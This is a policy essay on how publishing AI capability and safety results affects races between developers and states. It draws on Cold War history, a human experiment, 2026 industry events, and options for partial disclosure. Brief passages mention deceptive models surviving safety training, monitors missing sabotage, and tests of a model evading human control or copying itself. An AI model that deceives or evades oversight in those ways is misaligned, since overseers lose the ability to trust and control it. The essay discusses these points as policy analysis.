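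Safety publications could reduce false alarms because they describe what models can do, which satellite pictures of data centres don't show. If they cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 2%, about 70% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a state that fears sabotage has a reason to understate its progress, and AI Frontiers expects such disinformation. Someone the rival trusts would therefore need to check any reassuring report.

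Uncertainty also creates pressure to strike first. A government that thinks its rival may be about to attack has a reason to attack first, and each side knows the other can reason this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about who is stronger, and go to war, each expecting to win. Even an unjustified fear that the balance is shifting could make a government quick to act in a crisis.

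In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to MAIM's critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. This can be true even if the observability objection, which concerns how often states would act by mistake, is also right. If both are right, vague warnings are a particularly bad form of disclosure between states, because an announcement that a company cannot rule out some critical capability raises the alarm without giving a foreign government the details it would need to judge whether the alarm is false.

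## How rivals have reacted when capabilities became known

Emery-Xu and colleagues also test their race model, in which luck affects who wins, on four Cold War cases. They sort the cases by whether the state that was behind, or thought it was, could see its rival's capability, and by how far ahead the rival seemed.

| Case | Rival's capability | Gap | Risk the laggard took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | Hidden | Large | High |
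| The space race | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Hidden | Small | Low |
| The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

This pattern fits their model, but the historical record supports some of these classifications much better than others.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", meaning intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete. Instead the United States hurried to build its own ICBMs. In 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it found out that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

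American officials overestimated Soviet long-range missile forces but never agreed on one number. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top secret memorandum from May, lists what each service had forecast a year earlier. In September another memorandum, printed by the State Department, called the standing estimate of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". Later that month the intelligence agencies cut the estimate sharply in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

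| Date of estimate | Made by | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | The agencies jointly | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | The agencies jointly | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 |

Officials did not learn in 1961 that there were four missiles. That figure comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*, which gives it as something we know now. The American figure of 40 is about right, since the Defense Department counted 36 Atlas and 6 Titan missiles in mid-1961. "Over 1,000 by 1965" is slightly early for ICBMs alone, because the Historical Statistics of the United States give 897 intercontinental missile warheads for 1965 and 1,054 for 1966.

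The American missile build-up continued after the agencies lowered their estimate of the Soviet force on 21 September 1961. *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*, a draft memorandum from Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to President Kennedy, proposed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new type of ICBM, by the middle of 1967. The copy in the National Security Archive is dated 23 September 1961. McNamara knew about the downward revision, or at least its direction. He put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers and described its growth as deliberate, not a crash programme. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on alert by the end of 1967, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*.

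Better information changed so little partly because McNamara was planning for the middle of the decade, and the number of missiles the Soviet Union would have by then was "subject to Soviet decisions which may not yet have been made". He therefore made sure that the two countries would have about 850 ICBMs each in 1964 even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true. He also wanted enough weapons to strike back at bomber bases, airfields and missile sites after a Soviet attack, and his list of targets for 1967 included several hundred missile sites that did not yet exist.

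Domestic politics pushed the same way. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues that alarm about Soviet missiles served Democrats seeking the presidency in 1960, including Kennedy. After winning on that issue, his administration would have found it hard to announce that it needed no more missiles.

The new information may still have limited the build-up. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minuteman missiles by 1967. McNamara refused mainly because the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets. But he also wrote that if the Soviet Union built more than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond. Because he trusted American intelligence to warn him, he could expand the factories as a precaution and put off ordering the missiles.

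Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race if it had credibly shared its capabilities. The events of 1961 are some evidence against this, since the Americans learned roughly the truth and carried on. They are not a clean test, because by then the United States had committed to new missiles, and an honest Soviet account in 1957 might have had more effect. But that account would have required Khrushchev to admit weakness to a stronger enemy.

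The case also fits the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues less well than the table suggests. When information is private in their model, a weak party takes risks because it knows it is weak. The United States was ahead but believed it was behind, and the model does not allow for that mistake. The model covers a different risk, that of skipping safety work on a dangerous new technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such races from contests to build more of an existing weapon, and most of the thousand missiles were part of a contest of that kind.

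The Soviet Union also reacted, even though McNamara had rejected a force large enough to disarm it in a first strike, partly because he thought such a force might provoke an arms race. The smaller force he chose did not prevent an arms race. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that American forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers.

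### Sputnik

In the same month as Khrushchev's boast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Each country had known about the other's satellite programme, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch he gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed American satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

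Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the space race as a contest between close rivals who could see each other's progress. The Americans sped up after Sputnik, as expected when a disclosure corrects an underestimate, but it is less clear that they took more risk. They could respond within four months only because they already had most of what they needed. Their first successful satellite, Explorer 1, went up on an Army rocket and not through Vanguard, so some of the speed came from turning to a second programme, which need not mean taking more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous overall than many other technology races.

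The reaction to Sputnik is also hard to separate from the missile gap. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can carry a warhead a long way, and American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik* describes how Americans took the satellite as a sign that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in ICBMs. Sputnik was accurate evidence of Soviet rocketry, but it helped mislead Americans about the Soviet arsenal. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the two races in opposite corners of their table, one with a small, visible gap and the other with a large, hidden one, but the American public and government were reacting to both at once. A reader of a system card could similarly mistake a startling cyber-attack result for evidence about untested abilities.

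### South Africa's hidden bomb

South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. It assembled its first in 1979, had six by 1990 and then dismantled them. Neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb, so it feared isolation or retaliation and put secrecy ahead of speed. The United States was suspicious because South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and the US stopped exporting nuclear fuel to the country. But no rival started a weapons programme in response, and the wider international reaction was moderate.

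Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa's secrecy about its nuclear weapons avoided a race even though enmity was fairly high. But there might have been no race even if South Africa had published everything. If the rivals were the superpowers, the United States alone had more than 31,000 warheads in 1965 and would not have built more in response to six South African bombs. If the rivals were South Africa's neighbours, they may have lacked the means to build a bomb whatever they knew. The case does suggest that a weak state can avoid punishment by hiding its progress from much stronger ones, but a leading AI developer deciding whether to publish a system card is not in that position.

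Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example of a large and visible gap, but it has a similar problem. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb and chose not to race, while North Korea, whose enmity was higher, went ahead. The researchers argue that racing would be futile when everyone can see how far ahead the nuclear powers are, but they also mention the technology that members receive and the retaliation that a new programme risks. Those two reasons could restrain a government that did not know how many warheads the great powers held.

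### The German bomb that never came

Fear of a hidden rival helped start the American and British atomic programmes, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think that uncertainty about German progress also led the United States to favour speed over safety. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until the first test, in July 1945.

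Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. They describe this as something he later wrote to President Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt died in April 1945. Einstein was therefore speaking with hindsight, after Hiroshima. He had signed a letter in 1939 warning Roosevelt about a possible German bomb, but he did not work on the American one. His regret shows why one famous scientist lent his support, but it is not evidence that the government would have stopped.

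The dates suggest that it would not have. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test that worried Teller, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why the Americans went ahead with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent an enormous amount of money on the project. As with the missiles, by the time the news came that the rival was weak, the programme no longer depended on that rival.

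They also use the atomic bomb to argue that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the amount of uranium needed to sustain a chain reaction, ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough that the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb, and spending on the project rose to 0.4% of national income by 1944. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised spending on any promising weapon.

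One argument for an earlier, calmer period is that American, Soviet and German scientists kept publishing important fission results, by one account as late as 1942. But American physicists began censoring their publications in the summer of 1940, when nobody yet knew whether a bomb would need pounds or tons of uranium, so growing confidence in the bomb can't explain the censorship.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

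Several things changed at once in each historical case, but an experiment can hold most of them constant. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report an experiment with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half.

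Playing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. A player who chose it earned 2.4 points if the rival played Safe and 2 if the rival played Unsafe, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6, respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied.

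Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out all of that player's points. If the players tied, both were at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong in a nine-round race with the 90% maximum. Two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step with a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while the rival gets fewer than 9. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, but each can expect only about 7 points. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race is so dangerous for the same reason, that a narrow lead is worth so much. At the 10% maximum, two players who always choose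 Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so choosing Unsafe is hardly a mistake in that version.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict how they would play. The researchers added the 10% version later.

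The main finding comes from analyses done after these results were known. Across 2,888 choices from the second round onwards, players responded most consistently to their rival's previous choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113), which leaves out each player's first move. By the same estimates, a lead slightly raises the odds that a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival will do so again. That effect may be noise,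 but it does not fit the paper's title. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of any one move.

The experiment also can't compare openness with secrecy, because every player could see the rival's last move, progress, points and accumulated risk. But if players mainly copy each other, visible carelessness by one developer may do more damage than a visible lead, and visible care may spread too. The experiment doesn't show whether company boards behave like online volunteers playing for points.

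In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and found that the models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are poor evidence about strategy.

### Reactions in 2026

Several developers announced capabilities in 2026 before any customer could use them, which means reactions to the announcement can be roughly separated from reactions to the model. OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and released it on 3 September, so anything a competitor did because of Astra between those dates was a response to the warning.

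Anthropic published the Risk Report on Model 2 on 14 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The report covers the period up to 15 July, so Anthropic had probably started work on it before OpenAI's warning. Anthropic may have hurried the September release to get ahead of Astra, but it was releasing models so often that the timing needs no special explanation.

Between 28 May and 22 September, Anthropic put at least six models on general sale, about one every 23 days. On at least two thirds of the days in that period, its next release was less than three weeks away, so the fact that Claude Opus 5.5 came out 19 days after Astra doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was reacting to it. METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 before its release, so a version good enough to test existed by about 8 September, five days after Astra went on sale. Astra may have influenced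 the release date, but it can't have been the reason for building the model.

OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities five months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. The timing makes this look more like imitation, but OpenAI's framework had called for safeguards on dangerous cyber capabilities since 2025, so the two companies may well have responded to the same danger independently. Anthropic's example could still have made OpenAI's decision easier by showing that a developer could hold back its best model and stay in business.

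Looser safety rules are just as hard to trace to a rival's disclosures. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the same day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, which may be a coincidence. The reason it gave was about less careful developers in general, not any particular result a competitor had published.

The clearest examples of restraint followed a company's own bad news. OpenAI tightened its safeguards because of the Hugging Face break-in. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results, six days after Anthropic released a model that beat Astra on one public benchmark. The simplest race models predict that a close rival's release would have made OpenAI more inclined to release Astra. Either OpenAI cared little about the benchmark, or it was more worried about another incident.

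Leaders of AI companies were already talking about slowing down before these disclosures. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei discussed a joint pause in January, before Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview. Later documents may have made the idea more urgent.

The disclosures changed some outside observers' estimates, such as those in *My picture of the present in AI*, but that doesn't show that any competitor changed its plans. Anthropic's automation index is a cleaner test of whether rivals react to disclosures than any model, because it has no product attached. If a rival speeds up because Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, it is reacting to a published number.

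It is even harder to tell whether governments are reacting to published documents or to the models themselves. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, surprised American officials. The Chinese handbook made from the Claude Opus 4.7 card was a response to a document, but it was meant for practitioners and reveals little about official thinking in Beijing. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after the Mythos Preview card, the Astra warning and the break-in at Hugging Face. Any of the three could have given the two governments a reason to talk, and the break-in would have alarmed them even if no developer had published a system card.

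## Publishing safety results while showing less of the frontier

No event in 2026 clearly shows that a rival changed course because of a safety publication. Developers still have to decide what to publish, and they can often keep much of a result's safety value while revealing less about their best model.

Some safety findings are easier than others to publish without revealing how capable a model is. If researchers discover that a monitoring program misses a certain kind of sabotage, other developers can use that finding without knowing how capable the tested model was. This is harder for a test of whether a model can break into a network, because the danger is the capability itself. A developer can report the result less precisely or share it with fewer people, but it can't warn the public without revealing something about its frontier.

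### Subjects that give less away

Guest and Williams sorted possible topics for talks between Americans and Chinese by how likely each was to spread technical know-how or reveal capabilities. They list many lower-risk topics and explain how talks on those topics could become riskier.

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from using outside auditors before a release | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
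| Regulation | Whether one national regulator works better than several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms on what researchers should publish | How a company protects its models' parameters from theft |
| Safety risks | What published research implies | New problems seen in unreleased models |
| Safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour by a model | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
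| Evaluations | How to test whether a model could evade human control | How to test whether it could help make weapons |

A topic usually becomes risky when participants bring in non-public information about particular models. Tests for weapons skills are also risky because a country that explains its elicitation methods teaches its rival how to draw those skills out. Guest and Williams add that a country might prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their own offensive capabilities, since that would make it harder for them to plan their use.

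Guest and Williams think tests of a model's ability to evade human control are safer to discuss, because it is harder to see how a rival could use that ability against another country. Even these tests carry some risk, since METR's methods for judging whether a model can copy itself and act alone might help anyone trying to build a better AI agent.

Agreement between rivals is a poor guide to what they can safely share. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and ranked topics by how closely the two sides agreed. Reliability was among the shared concerns, but a detailed account of where a country's AI is unreliable would also show an adversary where to attack.

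### Why evaluations are harder to share

Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of technical safety work that rivals might do together. They judged verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't think rivals should avoid cooperating on the last two.

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. It can be limited to claims that all parties already know. For example, a verifier could check a developer's claim to have trained a model on a named dataset, which reveals much less than an investigation into what data the developer used.

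The Open Skies Treaty limits what verifiers can see. Its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft or supply its own, so it knows beforehand how much the other side will see.

Verification still has risks. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems. A rival that helps develop the checking method could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying people to find flaws.

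Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record common knowledge, so they expose few secrets, although states and companies sometimes use standard-setting to serve their own interests. The risks of sharing infrastructure vary more. The UK institute's Inspect software for running tests probably reveals little, but shared computing power could also help a partner train a harmful model.

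Evaluations do worse for several reasons:

- Elicitation techniques can directly improve a rival's models.
- A good measure of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to track their progress.
- Tests in fields such as cyber-attack may draw on sensitive national security knowledge.
- Joint testing may require access to the models themselves.

Tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems. So does basic research on what makes an evaluation reliable.

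### Enough to reassure, enough to exploit

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a trade-off that applies to any attempt to reassure a rival with evidence. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race costs both sides so much. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain it, because a state could prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors.

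A simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose a state gains 30 by arming in secret if inspectors miss it, and loses 20 if they catch it. The state gains by cheating unless inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 25 to the other side. Inspections certain to catch cheating would give that side military knowledge worth 50, and less thorough ones would give proportionately less. Once the chance of catching cheating is above 50%, the other side gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement, so no level of inspection suits both states. If certain detection gave away knowledge worth only 30, any level between 60% and about 83% would work.

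Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it no longer had the weapons, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count by spying, but not their armies or air forces.

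The trade-off is milder when checking one thing reveals few other secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. Developers therefore have good reason to look for evidence that supports one claim and reveals little else. This will often be difficult, because the records that show what an AI model can do may also show how the developer trained it.

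Some safety measures can be shared without revealing much about the technology they protect. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without exposing sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues take this example from Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

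A tool that flags unusual behaviour by an AI model might be similar, if it works without detailed knowledge of the model. A method that makes the model easier to steer fits the comparison less well, because it also makes the model more useful. The Soviet Union also couldn't learn from the American designs how many warheads the United States had or how powerful they were. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from information about the frontier.

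### Ways to reveal less

A developer can reveal less about its frontier by testing an older or open-weight model. Researchers have shown, for instance, that language models trained to deceive can remain deceptive after standard safety training. Guest and Williams conclude from this that developers shouldn't rely only on existing safety techniques, and a developer can act on that conclusion without knowing how capable anyone's best model is. The drawback is that the result may not hold for newer models, which are increasingly able to recognise a test. A developer could repeat the experiment privately on its best model and publish only whether the conclusion held.

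**Reporting a threshold instead of a score.** Suppose a rival thinks a model's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer reports that it is above 60. The rival now expects about 80, but the true score could be up to 20 points higher or lower. Safety researchers can't tell whether the model barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. The rival still learns the most alarming part, that the developer considers the model dangerous.

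**Giving a range.** A range tells researchers roughly how large an effect is, but developers need to choose its limits carefully. If a developer reports the same model's score as between 60 and 80 in one document and between 70 and 90 in another, readers can conclude that it is between 70 and 80. Bands fixed in advance, like the resolution of the Open Skies sensors, prevent this. They also hide any progress that stays within one band.

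Thurnherr advises state institutes not to share test results with their foreign counterparts by default before a model's release. After release, she puts the same results in a "gray area", to be decided case by case. Waiting until release to publish means outsiders can't criticise the risk assessment in time to affect the release, and it doesn't work for models that never go on sale.

A developer can send the full report to a regulator or state institute and publish only a summary, as California's law and the EU code already allow. Independent researchers then can't check the work, and a foreign government may not trust the regulator. Thurnherr adds that a developer which thinks an institute shares too much may stop volunteering information. For the most sensitive material, she suggests that institutes might share bilaterally with trusted allies rather than with their whole international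 network.

A developer can have an outsider confirm a claim. METR did something like this in its redacted study of Anthropic, but other researchers couldn't reuse the data. Bucknall and colleagues discuss "verifiable audits", which would let others check that an audit's reported results are accurate, and mention early signs that evaluators can keep test data private.

Outside confirmation can also make a claim more revealing, because rivals adjust their estimates further in response to a more reliable report. Confirmation therefore hides little when the claim is about the frontier itself. It is more useful for a claim that a safeguard works, because the developer wants to be believed and has less to hide.

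### One result in three versions

Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software weaknesses, shows what each step removes. The first version below contains what Anthropic published, and the other two are invented.

1. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.
2. Anthropic's best model is in the band from 0.75 to 1 on CyberGym, and its previous best was in the band from 0.5 to 0.75.
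3. Anthropic tested its latest model for cyber-attack skills and strengthened its safeguards. An outside evaluator has confirmed that the safeguards work.

The first version gives a rival an exact comparison with a model it can test itself. Safety researchers can compare the increase with earlier ones to estimate how fast the danger is growing.

In the second version, the increase could be anything from almost nothing to 0.5. Researchers still know that the newer model is better at reproducing software weaknesses, but they can't measure the trend or tell whether new safeguards are urgent. A rival loses the same precision but still learns that Anthropic has a better model than the one on sale.

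The third version removes the benchmark and the comparison. Without them, researchers can't judge whether the safeguards match the danger, whether the evaluator chose a suitable test, or whether other developers should expect the same problem soon. Rivals no longer see the score, but the new safeguards still suggest that something worried Anthropic, and without figures, rivals might overestimate its model.

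### When hiding the frontier backfires

The main objection to all these methods is that, if accurate information calms a race, a developer that hides its frontier loses that benefit. Suppose a rival believes a developer's model would score 85 on some test, but it actually scores 62. Publishing the score would correct the overestimate. Reporting only that the model passed a threshold of 60 would leave the overestimate in place and might strengthen it.

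The objection is strongest when developers are trying to slow down together, because a long delay before publication gives each of them time to build a secret lead. Guest and Williams also point out that states have sometimes stabilized relations by deliberately disclosing strategic capabilities. That is a reason to see disclosing less as a drawback, even when it protects the publisher.

Exact scores are most useful when rivals overestimate the publisher, or when developers have agreed to limit their pace and need to check on each other. In both cases it helps if an outside party confirms the scores, because a rival has reason to doubt a developer that claims to be weaker than expected.

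Reporting results in fixed bands or publishing after release makes more sense when a close rival underestimates the publisher and a small lead could decide the race. The full results can still go to a regulator, so someone outside the company can act on them. When the rivals are hostile governments, a domestic regulator is little help, and checks with limits agreed in advance are more promising. Findings about safety methods are the easiest to publish, because developers can usually test the methods on older models and share the results in full, unless a method would also make a rival's models more capable.

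A developer often won't know what its rivals believe, and two rivals may be wrong in opposite directions. It also can't safely choose between exact scores and bands after seeing the result. If it publishes exact scores only when they are reassuring, readers will soon treat every band as a sign of an alarming result. To avoid this, it would have to choose the format before running the test and use it whatever the result.
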